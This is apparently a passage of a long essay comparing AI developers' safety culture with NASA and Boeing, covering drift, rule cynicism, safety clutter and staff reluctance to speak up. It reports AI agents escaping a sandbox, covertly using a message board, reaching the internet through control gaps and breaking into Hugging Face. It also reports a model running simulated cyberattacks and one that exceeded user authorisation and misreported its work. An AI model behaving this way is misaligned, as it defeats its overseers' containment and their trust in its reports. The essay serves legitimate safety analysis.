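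The historical half of this argument has a selection problem. The paper concedes that its cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Plenty of organisations with tight schedules never have a disaster, so nobody investigates them at length. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, but the review collected studies that applied the idea of normalized deviance, so this finding is less surprising than it sounds. For the AI half, the paper relies on other academic work and on the public departures of researchers, but particular decisions at the companies are a better test.

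#### Production pressure

Two press reports describe OpenAI shortening its safety tests. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a model now had days. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI replied that automation had helped the company find "a good balance", according to The Decoder.

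Heidecke's reply is reasonable but incomplete. The number of days spent testing is a poor measure of quality, since an automated test can cover in an hour what took a person a week. But automation helps less with finding dangerous abilities that appear only after skilled people have worked with a model for a long time. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which kind of testing it cut.

When OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, one reason it gave was that it could now release better models "more often than ever", so it needed evaluations that could keep up, with deeper checks from time to time. The pace of releases therefore determined how the company tested. An organisation that put safety first would presumably let the time needed for a good test set the pace of releases. OpenAI could answer that the periodic deeper checks exist to show whether the fast tests still work.

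Barkett and colleagues also claim that the burden of proof at AI developers has moved as it did at NASA. A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, gives this claim some support. It was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Outside safety experts said that OpenAI's framework therefore required protections against misaligned behaviour by the model, and that OpenAI had not added them. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also operate on their own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability (Fortune, 2026).

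The framework can be read either way. Its table of requirements lists these protections for large-scale internal use of a High cybersecurity model, with no further condition. The wording about long-range autonomy is in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. OpenAI chose the reading that let it go ahead, under which the protections could wait until somebody demonstrated the danger. Five months later, other OpenAI models worked independently for days while breaking into Hugging Face.

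#### False assurance from past success

Barkett and colleagues say that each generation of models released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker, since no document from OpenAI or Anthropic gives a clean record as the reason for relaxing a rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* warns against relying on a clean record, in a footnote saying that new kinds of risk may need strong safeguards even if the harm has never occurred.

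The July break-in is the closest parallel to NASA's handling of the seals. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped from. Its monitoring focused on the internal work it considered riskiest and did not cover the cybersecurity evaluations involved. Agents caused an outage in an internal software service on July 4, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The security team removed exposed credentials and had rebuilt the service by July 8, and the evaluations resumed. Agents regained internet access that same day. Staff had treated a warning as a fault to repair, as NASA's engineers did, but for days rather than years.

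A company's own tests can give false reassurance about a model's safety. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set traps to test whether the model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute published a study at the end of September in which Astra misbehaved more often than its predecessors and spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks at much higher rates. The two sets of tests used different conditions, so both results may be correct, but reviewers who saw only OpenAI's results before launch would have been too confident.

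#### Structural secrecy

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an unusually clear example. In late May 2026, one of the company's internal teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. The leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Staff cleared it only by accident, when they rebuilt the service. The company concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals, and it has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who may stop a run.

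Nothing in this account suggests that anyone hid anything. One group had the observation, another had the authority, and for about six weeks the observation did not reach the second group, which is what Vaughan meant by the term. It is unclear whether commercial pressure had much to do with it, since government agencies and universities also divide work among teams that don't talk to each other. Staff at a hurried company probably have less time to pass on odd observations, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the May team was busy, unsure what it had seen, or ignored.

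#### Weakened independent oversight

Barkett and colleagues consider this the most advanced of the four mechanisms. AI developers define their own thresholds, run most of the tests and judge the results, as Boeing's employees did for the FAA. As a result, in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the company that wanted to use the model also made the final decision about what its own rule meant.

Like Boeing, AI developers certify the safety of their own products, but outside oversight of them has not eroded as it did for Boeing. The FAA had decades of authority before it was slowly captured, while AI developers have never had a comparable regulator. Outside scrutiny of them has grown since 2025, with new state laws and government testers who publish unwelcome results.

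Oversight inside a company can erode as well. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The report would be strong evidence of such erosion if it is right, but outsiders can't determine which account is correct.

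### Decisions that went the other way

OpenAI made three expensive decisions in favour of caution between August and September 2026, at a bad time commercially. Its revenue had grown 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) writes that some shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's training pause would be hard to explain if commercial interests always prevailed over caution.

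OpenAI said the security work around the two-week pause it announced in August had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It restarted its largest run on August 28, ten days after announcing the hold. Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect more distant ones, so the pause put the next product at little risk. 刘 quotes some online commenters who suspected that "paused for safety" could become a respectable way to explain a training run that was going badly. They had no evidence, but they were right that outsiders would struggle to distinguish a safety pause from a failing run.

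The September pause was broader. On September 20 an agent in training found a gap in the network controls that were supposed to keep it off the live internet, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed that this could not happen. It stopped the run, said that it would never resume training that model, and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system again, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The harm so far was trivial, since the agent had learned only that the capital of France is Paris. OpenAI still treated this small anomaly as proof that its safety argument was wrong and put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue, which is the opposite of what NASA did with the O-rings.

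*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, was less impressed and asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a superficial fix and restart as soon as possible (Exame, *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes*, 2026). Repeated pauses could become routine, each ending once staff have repaired the latest gap.

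Three days after announcing that pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had fallen short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The announcement came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially useful. Jain also said that models that stay strictly within their instructions tend to give up when they meet an obstacle, and that GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models. Customers pay for that persistence, so commercial pressure can influence what developers reward in training, long before they discuss a launch date.

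The cancelled release is only weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that markets already encourage firms to take care when an accident would hurt their own customers. Markets do much less to prevent catastrophes that would mainly harm outsiders, and Trout expects the race for market share and founders' overconfidence to distort decisions about those risks. On this view the training pauses are more impressive, since no customer would have noticed if OpenAI had carried on.

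### Telling learning from drift

A company that changes its safety rules may be lowering its standards or replacing rules it found to be poor. Barkett and colleagues admit that the departures, the revised policies and the gaps in testing fit either explanation, and that the full evidence for drift only appears after a disaster. They also acknowledge that engineers can inspect an O-ring far more easily than an AI system, and that AI developers know more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage.

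They propose a partial test. A company that is learning would revise its safety rules in response to new safety information, and the changes would refine or strengthen its thresholds. If it is drifting, revisions would follow competitive events, the wording would become more permissive, and the provisions about competitors would become more entrenched.

The timing of a change to safety rules is weak evidence of commercial pressure, because AI companies release models so often that almost any change will come a few weeks after a rival's launch. A rival's launch can also give a company a safety reason to revise its rules, for example by showing that a dangerous ability has arrived earlier than expected. The content of a revision and the company's stated reasons for it are therefore more useful evidence than its timing, although companies will prefer reasons that flatter them.

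OpenAI's revision of April 15, 2025 is mixed evidence for drift. As drift would predict, it added the clause that lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release. OpenAI also cited faster releases and a growing number of competitors among its reasons, and it stopped treating persuasion as one of the main risks it tests for. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". But an anonymous safety researcher told Fortune that persuasion is difficult to test for before release and that terms of service could deal with it.

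Other parts of the revision were stricter. OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate tracked risk and gave much more attention to models that misbehave inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the watchdog newsletter AI Lab Watch, called the new version "clearly better" but underspecified and totally inadequate.

Anthropic's policy revision of February 24, 2026 looks more like drift at first sight, because it made the policy more permissive for a competitive reason. According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. The new version dropped that commitment. GovAI says the main justification was a collective action problem, in which Anthropic would fall behind by slowing down alone while others kept the overall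 risk high.

Anthropic also gave reasons based on what it had learned. Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies ended after more powerful models had arrived. Some of the protections it had planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and it cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". The revision also added regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review.

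Normalization of deviance is a poor description of this revision, because Anthropic announced and explained the change, whereas Vaughan's engineers did not notice that their standard had moved. The company says it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but refused because this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Keeping the old promise while quietly making it meaningless would have been much closer to what happened at NASA. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by an Anthropic insider, adds that the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones, though readers could easily have thought the promise was firmer.

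Whether the revision was wise depends on the argument about competitors, which the test can't assess. If a careful company that pauses alone only gives the lead to a careless one, responding to competitive events was the right decision. But every company in a race can make this argument, and Boeing could have made it about Airbus. Altman took a different position in August, saying that the field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning as rapid AI progress raises safety, alignment*. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this contrast a bit of a "script flip".

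The changes OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 are the clearest case of learning. They followed a break-in and a worrying test result, and they made the rules stricter, with monitoring for every training run that uses tools and involves a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's explanations for the changes do not quite agree. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), but eight days later it described them as a response to that incident and, separately, to Astra's abilities. Both explanations are safety findings, so the changes count as learning in either case.

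Staff still have to be able to apply a stricter written rule under pressure. In August, OpenAI gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm after the most serious alerts. When the agent reached the chatbot on September 20, the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

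## Why do people become cynical about safety rules?

People mostly become cynical about safety rules because of what they see at work, such as managers who praise a rule and then reward staff for getting round it. Rule cynicism is the belief that a safety rule exists for show and that the people who set it don't mean it. Staff who believe this may still fill in the required forms, but they have little reason to do it carefully. Researchers have studied cynicism about employers since at least the 1980s, but mostly outside safety. For several of the explanations below, there is therefore better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it makes people cynical about safety rules.

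### Belief, feeling and behaviour

*Organizational Cynicism* (Dean, Brandes and Dharwadkar, 1998) defined cynicism about an employer as a negative attitude with three parts: a belief that the organisation lacks integrity; strong feelings about it, such as contempt, anger or even shame; and a tendency to run it down, often with sarcasm. One typical behaviour is to predict that management will abandon a quality programme as soon as it begins to cost money. An engineer who predicts the same of a safety test, and rolls their eyes when a manager mentions it, is a rule cynic.

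Surveys measure cynical beliefs about an organisation with statements such as it "says one thing and does another", an example from QIC-WD's research summary *Organizational Cynicism*. Cynicism about rules is narrower, because someone can think the company doesn't do what it says on one launch test and still trust its security rules.

Cynicism is different from disagreement because a cynic sees no point in arguing. An engineer who thinks a biology test measures the wrong thing, but believes that managers want it to work, will argue for a better one. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, was a critic but was not cynical about the rules, since he found the company's safety efforts sincere.

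Cynicism is hard to separate from distrust that the facts justify. Dean and colleagues deliberately left open whether cynics are right. They thought it virtually impossible to separate justified from unjustified cynicism, since one person may see layoffs as heartless and another as a principled attempt to save the remaining jobs. This seems right about an organisation's character, but a claim about a single rule is easier to check. If staff say that the company drops a test whenever a launch is late, somebody can count how many late launches skipped it. An employee who predicts the next waiver from a record of past ones is reasoning well. Cynicism adds a claim about motives, that nobody ever meant the rule seriously, and it often persists after the record has improved.

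Dean and colleagues also distinguished cynicism from a lack of trust. A new employee may not trust a company because they have no experience of it yet, whereas cynicism almost always comes from experience, which would make the employer mostly responsible for it. Abraham's *Organizational cynicism: bases and consequences* (2000) linked some forms of cynicism to broken psychological contracts, the unwritten expectations that employees have of an employer, but found that a cynical personality was the strongest predictor of cynicism about the organisation. Some people would doubt any rule, so one cynic on a team is weak evidence about the company, but personality is a poor explanation if most of a team turns cynical in the same year.

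Cynics can also be useful. Dean and colleagues thought cynics could curb the temptation to put expediency before principle. A cynic may be the only person willing to say aloud that a test is just for show.

### Leaders who say one thing and reward another

Dov Zohar, the psychologist who began the study of safety climate in 1980, argued that staff learn the real priority of safety by watching what managers do when it competes with speed. Almost every manager says that safety comes first, so staff learn very little from hearing it. They learn much more from how a supervisor reacts to a skipped check when the team is behind schedule. If the supervisor says nothing, or later praises the team for catching up, staff conclude that speed matters more than safety.

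Zohar tested part of this idea in an experiment published in 2002. Line supervisors received weekly feedback, based on short interviews with their workers, on how often they dealt with safety in their daily conversations. The supervisors' managers saw the same figures and used them to show that safety had priority. The supervisors talked about safety more often, minor injuries fell, and more workers wore their earplugs. Supervisors in the comparison groups did not change. The experiment is good evidence that workers respond to what their supervisors appear to care about. However, Zohar measured safety climate, not cynicism, and a worker can wear earplugs to please a boss while still thinking the rule is silly.

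### Rules that do not fit the work

Safety researchers call a deliberate departure from a rule a violation. James Reason and Patrick Hudson, a psychologist who studied rule-breaking in the oil industry, sorted violations by the reason people commit them:

- A routine violation is a shortcut that most people take and nobody objects to.
- An optimising violation brings some benefit to the person or the company, such as an earlier finish or a less boring shift.
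- A situational violation happens when staff cannot do the job within the rules, given the time, tools or people they have.
- An exceptional violation happens in an unusual situation, often an emergency that the rule's authors did not foresee.

Reason gives an example of a situational violation from British railways. The rules prohibited shunters, who couple wagons together, from standing between wagons that were moving toward each other. But the coupling was sometimes too short to connect unless the wagons' buffers were compressed, so to finish the job a shunter had to stand between the wagons as they met.

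Situational violations probably damage belief in rules the most, because conscientious people commit them. Suppose an AI developer requires engineers to get a colleague's approval before any access to a model's weights, but puts only one engineer on the night shift. When a training run fails at 3 a.m., the engineer can leave an expensive cluster idle until morning or break the rule. If managers know this and change neither the rule nor the shift, the engineer may conclude that the rule exists to assign blame. Hudson and colleagues found that oil workers who expected to have to break rules to get the work done were more likely to break them.

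Staff who routinely break safety rules are not always cynical about them. They may skip a check because they sincerely believe it is safe to do so, as in the normalization of deviance at NASA. An auditor may not be able to tell them from cynics, but explaining the danger to them might help, whereas a cynic would think the explanation, like the rules, was just for show.

### Safety clutter

Safety clutter is safety procedures and paperwork that do not make the work safer. Andrew Rae, David Provan and colleagues named the problem in 2018. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises the three ways clutter builds up, according to the 2018 study. An organisation may duplicate an activity, so that two forms do the same job. It may apply a rule outside its proper setting, such as by making office staff follow procedures written for dangerous fieldwork. Or it may specify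 a simple precaution in so much detail that it becomes a bureaucratic burden.

Clutter accumulates because adding a rule is easier than removing one. After an accident, managers face pressure to add something, but they rarely have a reason to look for things to remove. A manager who deletes a form also risks blame if an accident follows, while nobody gets blamed for keeping it.

Raheemy and colleagues studied safety clutter in the North American construction industry. They held three sessions of about seven hours each with 29 safety experts, and one researcher spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 building sites. They concluded that clutter is usually waste in how people carry out a safety activity, so the same meeting can be useful on one site and clutter on another. Some activities are worthless however people do them. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety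 systems, research finds* (2026) gives the example of using a company's total rate of recordable injuries to judge its risk of serious ones. It also quotes a safety coordinator whose company still had a generic policy that "does not match what we actually do now".

A worker who has filled in nine forms that led to nothing has little reason to expect the tenth to matter, even if it is the one that prevents deaths. Useless rules can therefore make workers doubt good ones. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) argues that the activities organisations carry out to manage safety are "primarily a performance", which may or may not also prevent injuries. The staff who carry out these activities are well placed to notice if they don't prevent injuries, which could also make them cynical.

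Raheemy and colleagues cite earlier research linking heavy compliance demands to cynicism, but their own study didn't measure it. They asked people to identify clutter, so the results can't show how common it is, and they say more evidence is needed to link clutter directly to serious injuries. Workers can also be wrong about what is useless. A check that has found nothing in five years may be a waste of time, or it may guard against something that happens once in twenty years. This is a particular problem for AI developers, because a test for a rare and catastrophic ability should find nothing on most models, and so will look a lot like clutter to engineers.

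### Plans written to reassure outsiders

The sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that promise control over disasters nobody has much experience of controlling. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke examined plans for large oil spills, evacuations around nuclear plants and recovery from nuclear war. Organisations wrote them partly to convince regulators and the public that the danger was under control. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, equipment should have reached the spill within about five hours under the oil companies' plan, but it took more than twice as long.

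Clarke thought many of the planners believed in their plans. A regulator that demands a plan will get one whether or not anybody knows how to carry it out. But employees further down know how many boats there are. If a plan assumes equipment they don't have, they learn that the company can publish a safety document without being able to do what it describes, and they may suspect the same of the next one.

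*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports interviews with eight people about how AI teams look for hazards in advance. One, a consultant, complained that some organisations did this analysis mainly to "placate newer talent" and not as a lasting way to manage risk. If so, the companies wanted to reassure their own recruits, who were also likely to find out why the analysis was done. This is one consultant's opinion from before ChatGPT, though the reluctance of others to talk is suggestive. The researchers approached 37 people through personal connections to get the eight interviews, and thought that fear of legal liability put some of them off.

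AI developers can hardly avoid writing some untested plans, because their safety frameworks cover abilities that no model has yet shown. An untested plan becomes a fantasy document when the developer presents it as one that works. Staff have less reason to be cynical about a plan that lists which safeguards don't exist yet, although such a plan also reassures outsiders less.

### Rules too strict to believe

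A very strict rule can also make people doubt that anyone means it. People in biosafety informally give the example of a requirement to wash for a full 15 minutes after getting a substance on your hands. Laboratory staff usually know what they are handling and how dangerous it is. If the rule demands far more than the danger seems to justify, the obvious explanation is that the institution wants to protect itself from blame. Staff then decide for themselves how long to wash, and may also do less than they are told when a rule is exactly as strict as it needs to be.

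This explanation is plausible and supported by anecdotes, but other anecdotes from laboratories suggest a different one. In a second-hand account of a high-containment laboratory that worked with COVID, staff had about a month of safety training and had to pass an exam before entering. Some still put off changing filters or batteries when their protective suits signalled that it was time, and worked through the night to finish experiments. The person telling the story blamed overconfidence, since nothing bad had happened before, and nobody in the account thought the rules were insincere.

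AI developers struggle to decide how strict their safety rules should be because researchers disagree widely about how dangerous the models are. A rule that seems absurdly strict to one engineer may seem barely adequate to another. The company can't make the rule match both of their estimates, but it can tell them which danger the rule is meant to address.

### A launch test waived three times

Managers sometimes have good reasons to waive a rule, but staff who don't hear those reasons have to guess. Research on organisational change offers some indirect evidence about what they guess. Dean and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Reichers, Wanous and Austin, which found more cynicism about change among employees who felt they had little part in decisions and received poor information. The three researchers advised managers to keep surprising changes to a minimum. Cynicism could also be a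 cause of poor information, because cynical employees may not read what managers send them.

An invented example shows how much an engineer can reasonably infer. A developer requires every new model to pass a two-week test of whether it can help with cyberattacks, but executives may waive the test. In March, with a launch running late, they waive it and give no reason. They do the same in June and September.

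Suppose the engineer thinks that leaders who mean the rule would waive the test at one in five late launches, for example because the model has barely changed, while leaders who keep the rule for show would waive it at four in five. The engineer starts out 80 percent sure that the leaders mean it, which is odds of 4 to 1. Each unexplained waiver divides those odds by four, because a waiver is four times as likely from leaders who don't mean the rule. The odds are 1 to 1 after the first waiver, 1 to 4 after the second and 1 to 16 after the third.

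| Waivers so far | Belief that leaders mean the rule, with no reasons given | Chance of a waiver at the next late launch, with no reasons given | Belief that leaders mean the rule, with good written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 32% | 80% |
| One | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Two | 20% | 68% | 80% |
| Three | 6% | 76% | 80% |

After March, the engineer should be unsure. Given the engineer's initial trust, the one waiver is about as likely to be a sensible exception as a sign that the rule is empty. By June, it is reasonable to suspect that deadlines take priority over the test. By September, the engineer has strong grounds for thinking that the rule is for show, and can expect the next late launch to go ahead without the test too.

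A written reason for a waiver can keep an engineer's trust from falling if leaders who don't mean the rule would struggle to produce one as good. Suppose the March notice says that the new model is a smaller version of one that passed the test in January, names the test lead who agreed, and promises to run the test within two weeks anyway. Suppose also that leaders who mean the rule waive it at one in five late launches, always with a reason this good, while leaders who keep it for show waive it at four in five but have such a reason only a quarter of the time. Both groups then issue a waiver with a good reason at one in five late launches, so the engineer's belief that the leaders mean the rule stays at 80 percent, even after three such waivers. It should rise if the promised test then takes place. A notice that cites "business priorities" doesn't help, because anybody could write it.

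The engineer can easily read too much into the waivers. The calculation treats the three waivers as separate pieces of evidence, but if the testing equipment was broken from March to September, they have a single cause and count as little more than one. The engineer may also overlook the late launches at which the test went ahead, because people tend to hear about waivers but not about tests that ran as planned. On these numbers, a test is four times as likely to go ahead if leaders mean the rule, so each one that did cancels out one waiver. Three waivers in six late launches would leave the engineer's belief where it started.

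Cynicism can also be self-fulfilling. An engineer who expects a fourth waiver may stop reserving people and computing power for the test. Running the test would then delay the next launch even longer, and the executives would have a stronger reason to waive it.

### What studies of AI practitioners have found

Three interview and survey studies of people who work on AI describe conditions that produce cynicism about safety rules, although none set out to measure it. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or studied red teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its faults before others do. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the "blue team", which defends the system, should win because this would avoid a lot of trouble later. Another said that leaders were furious after testers got into the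 systems behind a weather-prediction product, and ordered the testers to stop.

Staff probably find it hard to believe in a test after their boss has told them what the result should be. Timing probably explains much of the pressure. Eleven interviewees said red teaming began only after the software was built, when a serious finding means expensive rework, and four said it sometimes came just before release.

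An engineer at an online shopping company said that it would avoid being the least compliant on AI safety but that "we'll aim to be the second least". The engineer explained that violations were common, so regulators were unlikely to single the company out, and that the safest company would give its customers a worse experience. Staff usually feel cynicism about their leaders, but here it was closer to a business strategy, and a colleague who concluded that the company's safety rules were for show would have been largely right.

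Other interviewees clearly believed in their work. One found red teaming "very meaningful", and a team testing a therapy chatbot brought in human counsellors when users showed signs of distress.

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, studied product managers, who decide what a product team works on and when it ships. They interviewed 25 in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the US, the UK and Canada. Google funded the research. Their interviewees described the mixed signals that Zohar wrote about. One said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", and another saw "a void" between what companies write in their mission statements and what they do. In the survey, 37 percent named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using AI responsibly. 77 percent said it was unclear what responsible use meant, which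 is a different problem, since people can't be cynical about a rule until they know what it requires.

One product manager assumed that colleagues had already judged a tool responsible, since many teams had to sign off before anything reached the market. Such trust is nearly the opposite of cynicism, but it also means that nobody checks.

The survey also contains evidence that written policies are not always empty. People whose employers had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of having done adversarial testing, such as red teaming. Smith and colleagues call these people 14 times more likely to have done it, which overstates the difference. If 5 percent of people without a policy had done such testing, 14 times the odds would mean that about 43 percent of people with one had, roughly nine times the share. That is still a large difference, but respondents reported their own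 conduct, and companies that take testing seriously probably also write policies, so the policy may not be the cause.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, reviewing 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The studies cover fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. More than 120 of them mention that companies give this work less priority than building and releasing AI. Practitioners in several studies feared that their processes were turning into box-ticking, and people had come to do some documentation only for compliance. Deng and colleagues attribute this mainly to shortages of time, staff and money. If they are right, a process can turn into box-ticking even though nobody meant it to be just for show, and cynics who take it as a sign of bad faith will sometimes be wrong.

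The review also found progress. In the early studies, much of the work depended on individual enthusiasts, while studies since 2023 describe formal procedures and specialised jobs. Some practitioners' performance targets now include good documentation, so at least in those cases the company rewards what it asks for. But more formal procedures could also mean more clutter, and recent studies still report a fear of box-ticking.

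The count of 120 studies doesn't measure what share of companies or employees have the problem. Most of the studies rely on interviews, with 27 participants on average, and people who agree to discuss responsible AI with a researcher probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Only nine of the studies included anyone from Asia.

Very few participants in this research are known to have worked at a frontier AI developer. Ren and colleagues don't name employers, but five of their 17 interviewees were university researchers, and others worked on shopping, fashion or social media products. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, only a fifth of respondents worked in IT, nearly as many worked in manufacturing, and anyone who used a chatbot at work could qualify. Deng and colleagues break down their studies by country and method, but not by whether participants built the most capable models,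 so the number who did could be zero or several dozen.

Many staff at frontier developers think the dangers are real and want the rules to work, so they might be less cynical than these participants. But they might also become cynical faster. Someone who joined a company for its reputation on safety expects more of its rules than someone who took a job selling clothes, and is therefore easier to disappoint.

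## When do staff raise safety concerns, and when do they stay silent?

Staff tend to raise a safety concern when they expect somebody to act on it and don't expect to suffer for it. If either condition is missing, many people keep quiet, including people who are sure they are right. Most research on employee voice, which means speaking up to someone who could act on a problem, comes from hospitals, aviation and ordinary offices. For AI developers, there is a fair amount of evidence about the consequences staff can face for speaking up, but very little about how often they stay silent.

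### Risky or useless

In 2000, the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the term "organisational silence" to describe when staff widely withhold their concerns. They traced it to two beliefs that colleagues come to share, that speaking up is dangerous and that it is not worth the effort. They mostly blamed managers, who often dislike negative feedback and assume they know best. Staff tell each other how managers react, so a new employee can learn to keep quiet without having seen anyone punished.

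Staff may stay silent because they believe speaking up is risky or because they believe it is useless, and each belief needs its own remedy. An anonymous hotline reduces the risk, but does nothing for an engineer who thinks nobody reads the reports. Cynicism about the safety rules strengthens the belief that reporting is useless, because someone who thinks a launch test is just for show has little reason to report that a colleague skipped it.

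Some invented numbers show how the two beliefs combine. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in shares if dismissed, and believes that objecting to a launch carries a 3 percent chance of dismissal. The expected cost of objecting is $60,000. If they think the objection has a 5 percent chance of changing anything, it is worth making only if they value the change at more than $1.2 million. At a 50 percent chance, the figure drops to $120,000. Someone who believes the launch could contribute to a catastrophe may well value a change that highly, which might help explain why people in this industry speak up as much as they do.

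Junior staff are especially likely to keep quiet. Research by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that feeling powerless made people more silent, while a boss who seemed open made them less so, according to UNLEASH (2026), a human resources trade publication.

Amy Edmondson, who studies teams at Harvard Business School, accidentally found the best-known evidence that fear affects whether staff report problems. In the 1990s, she compared drug errors in eight hospital units and expected the better-led teams to make fewer, but their recorded error rates were higher. She thought nurses in these units were more willing to report mistakes because they did not expect blame. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then observed the units, and his ranking of their openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors.

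Eight units is a very small sample, and the study could not count the errors that nobody reported. But Edmondson's explanation is widely accepted, and it led to the concept of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members will not be punished or humiliated for speaking up. The explanation also implies that incident counts are hard to interpret on their own. If one AI developer's staff report 200 incidents in a year and another's report 20, the first company may be more dangerous, or its staff may be more honest.

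### Why aviation forgives pilots who report themselves

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting hazards. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. The system has received more than two million reports.

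The FAA will also normally not fine pilots or suspend their licences for breaking a rule if they report it within ten days, even if the agency learns of the violation in another way. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with a recent violation on their record.

Immunity makes people more likely to report mistakes because it makes silence the riskier choice. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude may be the only person who knows why. Without immunity, reporting the mistake gives the regulator evidence it might never have found. When reporting brings immunity, staying silent is riskier because an air traffic controller may have noticed the mistake, and a pilot who didn't report it has no protection.

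Denmark made a similar change for air traffic controllers in 2001, when a new law promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so immunity doesn't explain the whole increase, but a duty to report would probably have achieved much less if controllers had still expected punishment.

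These systems depend on what James Reason called a just culture, which requires someone to decide which mistakes are honest and which are reckless. Reason recommended asking whether an equally qualified colleague in the same situation might well have done the same. If so, punishing the individual is unfair and pointless, because the next person will make the same mistake. An engineer who misreads a confusing settings page and gives an AI agent internet access would probably pass this test. One who switches off the logs to meet a deadline would probably fail it. The exception is if the whole team does this, because then the problem is the team's practice.

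AI developers could copy much of this for mistakes that staff make themselves, but it would work less well for many of the concerns in the public testimony. A pilot reports their own error to a neutral body, whereas an AI researcher who thinks a launch is unsafe is reporting their employer's decision, and the person most likely to resent the report sets their pay. AI developers also have no equivalent of NASA, an organisation that staff at every company can confide in under rules that all the companies accept.

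### The survey behind the 82 percent figure

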